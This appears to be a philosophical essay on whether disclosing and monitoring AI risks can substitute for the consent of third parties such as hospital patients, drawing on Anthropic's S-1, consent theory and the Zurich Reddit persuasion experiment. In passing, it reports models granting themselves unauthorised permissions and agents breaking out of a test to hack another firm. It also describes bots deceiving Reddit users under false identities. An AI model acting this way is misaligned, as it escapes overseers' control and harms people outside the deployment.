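# Disclosure and Consent as Justifications for AI Deployments That Put Third Parties at Risk

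## The argument from disclosure and consent, and the people it leaves out

A person gives informed consent when they voluntarily authorise what someone will do to them, with adequate information and understanding and the option to refuse. In medicine, this consent is a large part of why a doctor may expose a patient to danger. A patient who takes an experimental drug has been told what could go wrong, could have refused, and personally bears the risk. AI companies also require customers to accept their terms before getting access. But the risk that somebody will use the system to attack a hospital falls on the people in its wards rather than on the customer. Those people have not agreed to anything and may never have heard of the product.

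Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are fairly open about such dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other firms published an open letter about AI-run cyberattacks that named hospitals among the places at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Several of these firms continue to deploy AI systems. Deployment here means making a system available, whether to the developer's own staff, to selected customers, to everyone, or as weights (the model's numerical parameters) that anyone can download. One justification that could be offered to the people in those hospitals is that the developer has told the public about the risk and monitors for harm.

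Others have noted the gap between patients and the public. TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023), an opinion piece for data professionals, contrasted the forms that patients sign with technologies that might kill people, for which "there is no consent form for the public to sign". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagined a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the family declines. Writing shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, Häggström observed that the driver had at least asked, while Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, the release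 might endanger.

### Who knows what, and who can say no

A deployment involves a developer, who builds the system and decides whether to release it, and investors, who fund the developer. Customers contract for access. Users work with the system, often under someone else's contract, as a pupil does when a school has bought it. A third party is anyone who has none of these roles and is exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

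| Party | What they learn | What they gain | What they risk | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whatever its own tests and monitoring turn up | Revenue, a higher valuation | Lawsuits, lost reputation, lost sales | The release itself |
| Investor | A prospectus with a long section on risk | A share of the profits | The money they put in | To buy the shares |
| Customer | The contract, and the developer's published reports | Use of the system | Faulty work, loss of access | To sign |
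| User | What the product, employer or school passes on | Help with a task | Effects on their own work and health | To use it, if no employer or school insists |
| Third party | What is public, if they go looking | Perhaps some of the wider benefits of AI | Injury, loss of services, death | Nothing |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed much of this in its S-1, the registration document a company files in the United States before it first sells stock to the public. The S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. In it, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, Anthropic admits that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Anthropic also gains from selling its models, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s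 IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It can choose to hold a model back, and NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* notes that it potentially gave up near-term revenue by limiting the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The developer also has a lot of control over what everyone else learns. Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology, writing in Persuasion (2026), complained that Anthropic alone decided what the world needed to know about Mythos and which partners would get to use it.

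Investors got the longest warning. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risk, and the risks listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. By the fourth day of the sales tour, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single share under the founders' control carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors who buy have little say afterwards, though they were free not to buy.

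Customers and users get less disclosure but still have some choice. Anthropic's terms for schools restrict use to educational purposes and let the company end a school's access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. The school can reject those terms, though a pupil there may find that harder. Users also face risks themselves. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) highlights Anthropic's statement that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood, and that some capabilities may come to light only after deployment. Anthropic made that statement in a document for investors, which few users are likely to read.

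The argument from disclosure and consent leaves out people who are "neither users nor direct participants in a service", as the legal scholar David Sella-Villa (2026) describes them in *Third Party Privacy Problem*. His example is a pedestrian who never ordered a ride. A passing driverless taxi identifies the pedestrian, tracks their movements and stores the data. Sella-Villa's concern is privacy law, which mostly assumes a one-to-one relationship between a company and the person whose data it holds. A patient in a hospital under attack is in the same position as the pedestrian but has much more to lose.

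Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of AI harms, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus covers third parties only so far as harm to them might cost the company money. He writes that the victims of the harms in his register have borne them "mostly without consent or return". In November 2026 four American non-profit groups sued five developers to freeze work on the most advanced models. One of the groups' leaders wants the freeze to last until the public has "a say and a stake" in the technology, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

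The same person can be both a consenting party and a third party, as when an Anthropic shareholder ends up in intensive care. The justification is hardest to defend for people who have only ever been third parties.

### The argument in steps

An Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", a charge that Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) took up. Someone who takes chances with other people's lives owes them a reason. The reason at issue here ties two practices to the idea of consent. Disclosure means giving others information about a risk. It asks nothing of them and gives them no power to refuse. Monitoring means watching a deployed system and its use in order to detect harm and act on it. In steps, the justification runs:

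1. Consent makes permissible a risk that would otherwise wrong the person exposed to it.
2. Where a developer cannot get each person's consent, public disclosure or a public procedure can stand in for it.
3. Monitoring keeps the risk within what the developer disclosed, and lets the developer stop the risk if it grows.
4. The developer discloses the risk and monitors the system.

So the deployment is permissible.

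Premise 1 comes from medicine. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes the "morally transformative nature" of informed consent, which makes permissible acts that would otherwise be illegal or unethical. Without it, a surgeon's incision would be an assault. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) applies the idea to software that acts on a person's behalf. In one example, a program helps its user, Alice, share a photograph that has other people in it. Alice can consent only for herself, so the others must also agree, and ideally so should anyone the action might harm.

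If that standard applied to the risk of an attack on a hospital, the developer would have to ask millions of people for consent, and any one of them could block the release. Häggström sees the same difficulty in every large engineering project, since none could continue if each person affected had a veto. Premise 2 avoids this difficulty, and it has a precedent in research ethics. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) deals with research, much of it online, whose subjects often do not know they are taking part. It gives researchers a decision tree in which the first question is whether individual consent is possible. If the scale of the study, the anonymity of the subjects or the nature of a public platform rules it out, the researchers can seek the consent of a group or community, send out public notices, or ask an independent ethics board to waive the requirement.

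Among these substitutes, a community or an ethics board can reject a proposal, but a public notice only informs people. Premise 4 mentions disclosure and monitoring but no public procedure, so a developer who relies on the argument as it stands is relying on the notice.

Premise 3 is included because people agree to a risk of a certain kind and size. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of a stroke has not accepted a 20% chance, and if a trial drug turns out to be that dangerous, the doctors should stop giving it. Monitoring a deployment likewise lets the developer notice when the risk is greater than described, and withdraw access or change the system.

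Whether premise 4 holds depends on the facts about each developer. Developers usually disclose through a system card, a published report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies publish more. In a separate report on catastrophic risk, Anthropic lists automatic monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude Code (its programming tool), monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and a channel for outside users to report problems.

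If "can stand in" means that disclosure replaces consent whenever the developer does it properly, the conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The conclusion answers only the complaint of the people exposed, so a deployment might still be wrong for some unrelated reason, such as a broken contract.

### How harm reaches third parties

The most familiar route is misuse by a customer. Anthropic (2025) reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, and extort them. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Any dealings the victims had with Anthropic played no part in the theft. Becker's Hospital Review's *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims* cites a Wall Street Journal account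 that other criminals use AI to speed up attacks on hospitals' remote-access networks.

Harm can also come from a system doing something nobody intended. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a system may pursue a goal in a way that fits its instructions but is still "contrary to the user's actual intent". It has seen models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", a passage that Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes for companies checking their insurance. The unintended action could be a break-in at another organisation, which the customer may not have expected any more than the victim did. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives access to third-party systems as one of Anthropic's own examples.

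Accidents can happen in testing, without any customer involved. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another technology firm, without OpenAI's knowledge. A developer's terms of service have no bearing on an event like that, since nobody outside the company was using the system at the time.

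### An invented example: the hospital outage

A hypothetical example with invented numbers makes the premises easier to test. Suppose a developer releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a hospital outage, by any of the routes above. The outage would kill 50 of the 50 million people exposed to the risk. Assume also that the developer publishes these figures in its system card and monitors the model's use, which makes premise 4 true.

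*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes estimating the risks of frontier AI as extremely hard, and counts the lack of reliable estimates as the main limitation on any rule that sets a maximum level of risk. In 2025, Häggström likewise found no reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe from releasing a new model.

The toll of fifty deaths is also a stipulation. Hospital outages do happen, and The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites an American count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, with diverted ambulances and cancelled operations among the results. But fifty deaths is much worse than the outcome in Romania, where hackers got into hospital systems in February 2024 and officials took more than 100 hospitals off the internet. According to Business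 Today's *No screens, no systems*, staff went back to paper, most hospitals were close to normal within five days, and nobody reported a death or serious harm to a patient.

Two figures follow. The collective risk is the expected number of people harmed across everyone exposed over a stated period, here the number of deaths in a year:

1/1,000 × 50 = 0.05 expected deaths a year.

That averages out to one death every twenty years, but the deaths would happen fifty at a time, in rare bad years.

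The individual risk is the probability that one given person is harmed over the same period. A person dies only if the outage happens and they are among the fifty. If everyone exposed is equally likely to be among them, that gives:

1/1,000 × 50/50,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000, or one in a billion a year.

The assumption that everyone faces an equal chance is a simplification, since someone on a ventilator faces a higher risk than someone in good health. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore an average over the 50 million people, and multiplying it by 50 million gives the collective risk of 0.05.

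Each person's risk can change without changing the expected deaths. It would halve, for example, if the same outage threatened 100 million people and still killed 50. Häggström's extinction case is an extreme one because everyone dies if anyone does. He multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of basing a verdict on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Each person's risk in his case is the full one in a million, whereas in the hospital example it is a million times smaller than the chance of the outage.

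Both hospital figures are also for one model over one year. Häggström points out that risks accumulate when each new release gets the same allowance. Ten such models running at the same time, with independent risks, would raise the collective risk to 0.5 expected deaths a year and the individual risk to about one in 100 million.

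## What individual consent can justify, and for whom

Few people would dispute premise 1, that consent can make a risk permissible, for a patient who agrees to surgery, as long as the consent is genuine. Bioethicists have worked out in some detail what genuine consent takes. An Encyclopedia.com entry, *Informed Consent*, gives a list of seven elements from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, of which five matter here. The patient has to be competent, meaning able to understand and decide, and has to decide voluntarily. The doctor discloses the material facts, and the patient understands them. Then the patient authorises the treatment. (The remaining two are the doctor's recommendation and the patient's decision in favour of it.)

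Beauchamp's earlier book with Ruth Faden, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), treats informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. Authorisation requires more than knowledge, since a patient might read and understand the entire leaflet for a drug without giving anyone permission to inject it.

In the hospital outage example, the developer publishes its figures, which discloses them to anyone who looks. It is more doubtful that the public understands them. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many participants in medical research fail to grasp statistical information about risk even when it is given in plain language. Here the public gets a technical report, with nobody to explain it. Some of the 50 million people exposed are infants or unconscious, and so not competent to decide. Nobody has given authorisation, because the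 developer hasn't asked for it.

Publishing a system card informs the public about a deployment without letting them accept or refuse it. A developer might argue that even people who skipped the card had the opportunity to read it. Some philosophers do think a research participant's consent is valid even if they understood little, so long as the researchers gave them a fair opportunity to understand. But that participant was also asked whether to take part, and agreed when they could have refused.

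### Waiving a claim

Philosophers often explain consent as the waiving of a claim. Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* borrows the legal scholar Heidi Hurd's line that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". A homeowner has a claim that other people stay out of her house, and when she invites a guest to dinner, she waives that claim for that guest and that evening.

In the general form of consent that Eyal gives, A consents to B's doing something to A, under a certain description. The person who agrees is the same person who undergoes the act. A homeowner, for example, can't invite a guest into the house next door.

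The developer in the hospital example could add a clause to its terms under which customers accept the risk of a hospital outage. Even if a million customers signed, a patient on a ventilator would have the same claim against the developer as before, because customers cannot waive the patient's claim. At most, they would waive their own. Investors can likewise accept the loss of their money, and the developer's employees can accept the hazards of their own work.

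People sometimes consent for others. If a patient can't decide, a relative or another proxy may consent, but the proxy's job is to decide on that patient's behalf. No patient has given a customer that job, and the customer has their own interest in getting the product.

The shareholder who ends up in intensive care is a harder case, because they bought the stock after being given 93 pages of risk warnings. But as the philosopher Karamvir Chadha explains in *Conditional Consent*, people can waive some of their claims and keep others. Someone who buys a share accepts that they may lose the purchase price. The purchase can't easily be read as permission to endanger their ventilator, and *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* makes understanding what one is authorising a condition of valid consent. Even if a prospectus did ask investors to accept bodily harm, an investor's agreement would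 not waive the claims of other patients.

Medical consent can also be withdrawn. A patient can call off an invasive treatment and a research participant can leave a trial, even after signing a consent form. A developer could let a customer withdraw in a similar way by closing their account. But if it has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't undo the risk, even for people who actually consented and later change their minds.

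### Silence and carrying on

People give express consent by saying yes or signing. A developer could argue that the public has consented less formally, by hearing the warnings and carrying on as before.

Tacit consent is actual consent that a person gives by not objecting. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient silently holds out an arm, most people would say the patient has agreed. The philosopher T. R. Edward discusses an example from A. John Simmons in which a chairman makes an announcement to the board and nobody objects. Simmons thinks silence can count as consent there, but only if there is a reasonable period in which objections are invited or appropriate, and objecting is reasonably easy. The board members in the example also all know about the announcement. Simmons (1998) adds in an encyclopedia entry (*Forms and conditions*) that binding consent has to be voluntary,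 which rules out coercion and unfair bargaining advantage.

Suppose a woman reads the open letter of August 2026 about AI-run cyberattacks, understands it, and goes on using the internet. It's hard to say what she should have done to refuse. Nobody told her that staying online would count as agreement or set a period for objections. She could stop using the internet, but she might lose her job and much of her social life.

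It also wouldn't work, because the hospital would still be online and the ambulance would still take her there if she had a stroke. Someone who has never touched a computer runs the same risk. Her silence could count as consent only if there were some act that she knew would count as refusing and whose consequences she could bear, and there is no such act.

Under opt-out organ donation, doctors may take a dead person's organs unless that person had registered an objection. Defenders say this respects people's choices because opting out is easy, but some bioethicists still call the presumed consent a fiction. The case for presuming consent is weaker for AI deployments that could enable cyberattacks, because people can't exempt themselves from an attack by registering an objection.

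American lawyers have had a similar argument. Wisconsin treats driving on its roads as consent to a test for alcohol. *Dangerous Fiction of Implied Consent* (2022) opens with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's objection when the Supreme Court heard a challenge involving a blood test: "It's not consent, no matter how much you call it 'implied' or 'presumed'." In *If You're Reading This, It's Too Late*, Michelle Tomkovicz (2020) argues on constitutional grounds against governments announcing that some ordinary action will count as consent to a search. These arguments concern the limits on state searches, so they don't settle what a private company may do. But a developer who relies on tacit consent uses its warnings in much the same way, and the third parties it puts at risk may not even have an option comparable to a Wisconsin driver's choice to stay off the road.

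Another version of the idea infers consent from choices people make elsewhere. Most people accept a far higher chance of dying on the roads than one in a billion a year, so perhaps they have already accepted the hospital risk too. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines this reasoning for proposals to counter climate change by deliberately altering the climate. Wong objects that it needs an objective measure of risk for comparing technologies, and that it assumes people's values carry over from one part of life to another. Someone may accept the danger of driving to get to work but not accept a smaller danger for somebody else's profit. Wong also worries that experts could decide for everybody else by inferring the public's consent from their own figures. For AI, experts would not have reliable figures to use.

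### What people would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions. Doctors rely on it in emergencies when they treat an unconscious stranger on the grounds that most people would want the treatment and nothing suggests that this patient wouldn't. A developer could say that rational, well-informed people would accept a one-in-a-billion annual risk of death in return for the benefits of AI, and that might well be true.

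An AI deployment doesn't have third parties' consent just because they would have agreed to the risk if asked. If a woman takes her neighbour's car without asking, she has taken it without permission, even if he would gladly have lent it. His willingness may make the act less bad, but he hasn't waived any right.

Wong reports a doubt of this kind from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and adds that hypothetical consent may be redundant. If the imagined agreement matters only because its terms are fair, one can appeal to their fairness directly, without imagining an agreement. In the hospital example, the dispute would be over how large the benefits are, who gets them, and whether the risk is as low as the developer believes. These are reasons for or against imposing the risk, and they have to be judged without appeal to consent.

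A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent because the patient can't be asked, the treatment is for the patient's own sake, and the doctor must respect a refusal if the patient wakes up. This doesn't justify a developer exposing people to the risk of a hospital outage, since most of them are awake and the developer is running the risk at least partly for its own revenue.

Another problem is who decides what the imaginary people are like. They may agree to different things if they are perfectly rational than if they face the ordinary shortages and imbalances of power of the real world. Wong doubts that any one set-up would be acceptable to everybody when a technology could change how people live, because people hold incompatible views of what a good life is. A patient hoping for a cure and a translator who expects to lose her livelihood might not agree on how to frame the choice,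 let alone on the answer.

### Hansson's veto problem

If third parties haven't consented in any of these ways, asking for their consent may not solve the problem. In 2006 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent doesn't carry over from medicine to decisions that affect whole groups.

A doctor knows who the patient is, and the patient's refusal settles whether that patient is treated. A company often can't identify so precisely whom its project will affect. When the effects are long-lasting, some of those people haven't been born yet, as Wong points out about geoengineering.

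Suppose the company could draw up a complete list, and gave each person on it a veto. One refusal could then block the whole project, and Häggström adds that the technological progress that has made the world richer would grind to a halt. Some arithmetic on the hospital example shows how likely a refusal would be. If each of the 50 million people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the developer should expect

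50,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 50 refusals,

and the chance of getting none at all would be about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²². Even if each person's chance of refusing were only one in 50 million, the developer would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one refusal. The person who refuses wouldn't need a good reason, and could hold out for money.

If nobody gets a veto, the company can consult people or follow the majority, and the project can proceed, but over the objections of some of the people it endangers. Hansson thought it inappropriate to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

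Hansson also objected that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they might have wanted a say in what the alternatives were. Lotte Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, gives a reason why this matters more for technology than for medicine. Patients mostly share their doctor's aim of making them well, so a consent form need not ask about the aim. The aims of a new technology are often part of the dispute. Some opponents of 3G phone masts, for instance, complained that the masts served only luxury and that the existing network was good enough. A form asking whether they accepted the risk would have missed this objection. Asveld concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine does, one that gives each individual less decisive authority.

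Hansson did allow for informed consent between a company and its individual customers or employees. That fits the account of consent as a waiver, since these people can accept or refuse a risk for themselves.

The veto problem shows only that individual consent is the wrong test for a risk to millions of people. It seems unfair to blame a developer for lacking everyone's consent when nobody could get it, but the developer may still fail a better test. When a government changes its traffic rules, the number of accidents can change on a large scale, and as Eyal observes, hardly anyone thinks each citizen has to consent. It would still be wrong for a road authority to take down its stop signs to save a little money, and one could explain why without mentioning consent.

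Häggström draws a similar conclusion about AI. He accepts that the medical notion of consent doesn't suit large engineering projects, but denies that AI companies may therefore proceed without democratically legitimate collective consent, which comes from voting and representation rather than individual waivers. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) go further in setting consent aside, arguing in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. Even if they are right, whoever overrides a refusal needs a reason that outweighs it, and a published warning doesn't obviously provide one.

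### People the researchers could have asked

The veto problem excuses a developer from seeking consent only if one person's refusal would stop everyone else's project. Some uses of AI on the public can leave out anyone who refuses. University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment of this kind between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. They secretly had AI systems join the arguments.

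In *How Far Did They Go*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments in the archive that the forum's moderators later released. (The Decoder put the total at 1,783.) For each post, the researchers' software generated sixteen possible replies, had a language model judge them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. In one version, other models guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history to tailor the reply to them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

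The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the instructions to the models said the users had "provided informed consent". The users had not consented. The researchers went on to tell the models not to worry about ethics or privacy, so they evidently saw that consent would have made a difference. They informed the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment was over.

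These users were the subjects of the experiment, whereas the patients in the hospital example are bystanders. The researchers picked out each user, sometimes studied their past posts, and replied to them, so they could have messaged them first. The moderators weren't hostile to research either. They said they had already helped more than a dozen teams, according to 404 Media's report as reposted by Administrata, and they had no objection to an OpenAI experiment that used an offline archive of the forum.

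The researchers defended themselves by saying that AI persuasion is important to study. They might also have worried that people argue differently when they know their opponent is a machine. But they could have recruited volunteers and told them that some opponents would be machines, without saying which. Anyone who disliked the idea could have declined, and the study could have gone on without them.

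The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its recommendations were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Afterwards, the university gave the project's leader a formal warning but rated the risks as minimal, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university then promised stricter reviews that would include coordinating with online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

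Even if the university was right that the risks were minimal, the users had a complaint, because the researchers had experimented on them without asking. The patients face a much worse harm, but their complaint is different, because the developer isn't using any of them as a subject and couldn't say in advance which of them to ask. Still, a developer that secretly tested how persuasive a new model is on its own users would be in the same position as the Zurich researchers, and it couldn't use the veto problem as a defense.

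The Reddit experiment also had bystanders who read the threads without posting, and the researchers had no way to list them all. Medical research has faced a similar problem when trials put non-participants at risk.

### Consent to a faulty product

Even when a developer can ask for consent and gets it, that consent may not be enough to justify a deployment. In the Bioethics Today editorial on disclosure as absolution, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London compare two uses of AI in medicine. One is a chatbot that screens patients for depression before a therapy appointment, and patients can decline to use it. The other is an automatic alert in a hospital's records system that flags patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Neither the patient nor the clinician can usually opt out of the alert.

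In both cases, Spector-Bagdady and London want good evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair before asking which choices belong to the patient. If a doctor has credible reason to think a tool is faulty, a patient's signature doesn't make it acceptable to use. Spector-Bagdady and London are especially critical of "front-door consent", where patients sign a long form, usually without reading it, because otherwise they would have to go without care at that clinic.

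The objection that adults are entitled to take bad bets with their own lives applies only to people who chose the bet, not to a patient who loses their ventilator in an outage. People who join trials of experimental drugs do choose something like this, but the trials usually go through an independent safety review, so the participants' consent is not the only safeguard. Consent also has legal limits. Simmons notes that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you.

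A developer therefore can't make up for inadequate safeguards by publishing a frank system card. Anthropic's admission that it cannot guarantee its safeguards are adequate helps people decide whether to buy its shares or its product, but it doesn't make the safeguards work any better. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal hospital outage was too high before the developer disclosed it, it is still too high afterward.

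## Whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs them

Premise 1 assumes that exposing someone to a risk without their consent wrongs them, which isn't obvious in the hospital example. Most years have no outage, and even in a year with one, all but 50 of the 50 million people exposed survive. If the developer doesn't wrong those people, it doesn't need their consent or any substitute for it, and it could drop the argument from disclosure.

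The usual example of how risk alone can wrong someone is a game of Russian roulette. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The gun clicks, and she never finds out. Almost everyone thinks he wronged her. In her essay "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points to some signs that the man infringed a right: he couldn't defend himself by saying how much he enjoyed the game, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him. So people seem to have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed.

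But almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Robert Nozick discussed this difficulty in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), using examples that include mining, trains and driving. Smith's example is a man whose toaster might start a fire that kills his neighbour, a risk Smith puts at around one in billions. If every such risk infringes a right, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may drive or use a toaster. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if only actual harm infringes a right, the sleeping woman has no grounds for complaint.

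The hospital example resembles the toast example because each person's risk is one in a billion a year, about the same as the neighbour's. It also resembles the roulette example because the chance that anybody dies is 1 in 1,000, as with a revolver that has a thousand chambers.

### Setting a threshold

The obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above a certain size, so that it covers a 1 in 6 chance of being shot but not the toaster. But it's hard to see why the threshold should be 1 in 500,000 rather than 1 in 400,000. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that without an adequate account of the threshold, the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk.

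People can also stay below any threshold by splitting the risk. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the man with the revolver first picks it at random from a pile of 100,000. Only one of them is loaded, with a single bullet in its six chambers. His chance of killing the sleeper is now 1 in 600,000, so by that standard he infringes no right. Yet it's still a terrible thing to do, and a bystander may stop him.

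Another example, which Smith takes from McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), splits the risk between people. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in the pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. If he dumps it in the river, a million people downstream each run a risk of one in a million. With a threshold somewhere between these figures, the pond infringes a right and the river doesn't, which makes the river the better choice. But if the risks are independent, the chance that he harms at least one person downstream is

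1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

An AI deployment is a lot like the river. With the threshold at 1 in 500,000, the risk that the developer in the hospital example imposes on each person is 2,000 times too small to infringe anyone's right. A developer whose model endangers a single patient, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing them, is far above the threshold, although it can expect to cause only a fiftieth as many deaths. The rule also does little about the accumulating releases that worry Häggström. It would take 2,000 models as dangerous as the one in the example to bring each person's risk up to the threshold. By then the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and each developer could still say that its own model was far below the threshold.

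A regulator could instead limit collective risk, and that might be sensible, but the limit would no longer describe a right that any particular person has.

### A right that can be outweighed

McCarthy holds that people have a right against any risk of harm, however small, but that a good enough reason can outweigh that right. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues for this right because it lets a theory of rights explain what people commonly think about imposing risks.

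One of McCarthy's examples is a person who suddenly falls ill and takes a life-saving dose from someone else's stock of a drug, because there is no time to ask. The patient infringed the owner's right to the drug, but most people would say the patient acted permissibly. McCarthy thinks everyday risks work the same way. Making toast infringes the neighbour's right, but the burden on the neighbour is tiny and there is a reason to do it.

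But the reason is only that toast is nice. If that can outweigh a right, rights don't count for much. This objection is known as the cheapening of rights. Smith thinks one can accept the drug example and still deny that a craving for toast could ever justify infringing someone's right.

McCarthy also needs to explain why playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast, when both infringe the same right and the risk in each is small. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he says that the player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with two cases. In one, somebody offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he will play the 100,000-revolver game on the sleeper. The man only wants toast and doesn't wish to endanger her, but what he does is hardly any better. In the other, a man runs his toaster purely to endanger a neighbour he hates. His motive is ugly,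 but the neighbour would be wrong to break his fingers over it.

On McCarthy's view, the developer in the hospital example infringes 50 million rights. This helps third parties because the developer owes them a good reason, whereas with a threshold it owed them nothing. It's less clear how much 50 million tiny infringements weigh. If each counts in proportion to the probability of death, together they weigh the same as 0.05 deaths a year, and the right adds little to the figure for collective risk. If each has some minimum weight however small the risk, together they could rule out anything that affects a whole country, including new traffic rules. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a good enough reason, such as a benefit that the people at risk share.

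### What the sleeper might have lost

Other philosophers, such as Claire Finkelstein, deny that the roulette was harmless. She argues that people prefer not to be at risk, and that thwarting this preference makes them worse off. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, answers that people mostly want to avoid risk because they want to avoid harm. He gives the example of a man who wants snow so that he can ski, and who gains nothing from the snow if he stays at home. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, adds that a guardian who knew in advance that the gun wouldn't fire would pay nothing to have the risk removed.

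John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone can set back their autonomy before anyone gets hurt. On his view, leading an autonomous life requires a range of acceptable options, and imposing a risk can remove some of them. For example, someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps on the trap.

A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agrees with Oberdiek that risk can wrong people but asks what the victim has lost once the danger has passed and their options are restored. A reply to the review compares two ways of threatening someone in a chair. A gun will kill them only if they sit still, while a contraption will kill them if they move. The contraption rules out nearly everything they could do, so on Oberdiek's account it should be the more serious threat. But the gun is worse for someone who was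 planning to stay in the chair.

Bowen points out that the sleeper isn't choosing anything while the gun is aimed at her. Very young children and people with late-stage Alzheimer's have no autonomy of this kind to lose, and playing Russian roulette on them is obviously wrong. Rowe describes a woman who tries to shoot a man on a park bench with a revolver she reasonably believes has one bullet and five empty chambers. The bullet is really a blank, so he was never in danger and his options didn't change, but she still wronged him. Rowe thinks what makes such an act wrong doesn't depend on the risk being a harm.

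The option at stake in the hospital example is going to hospital safely, and it would be a stretch to say that a one-in-a-billion risk takes that option away. The people in most danger are on ventilators, and many of them are in no state to choose between options. On Oberdiek's account, there is little wrong with this single release, though there could be more to object to if many deployments made hospitals dangerous enough that people began to stay away.

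### Being at someone's mercy

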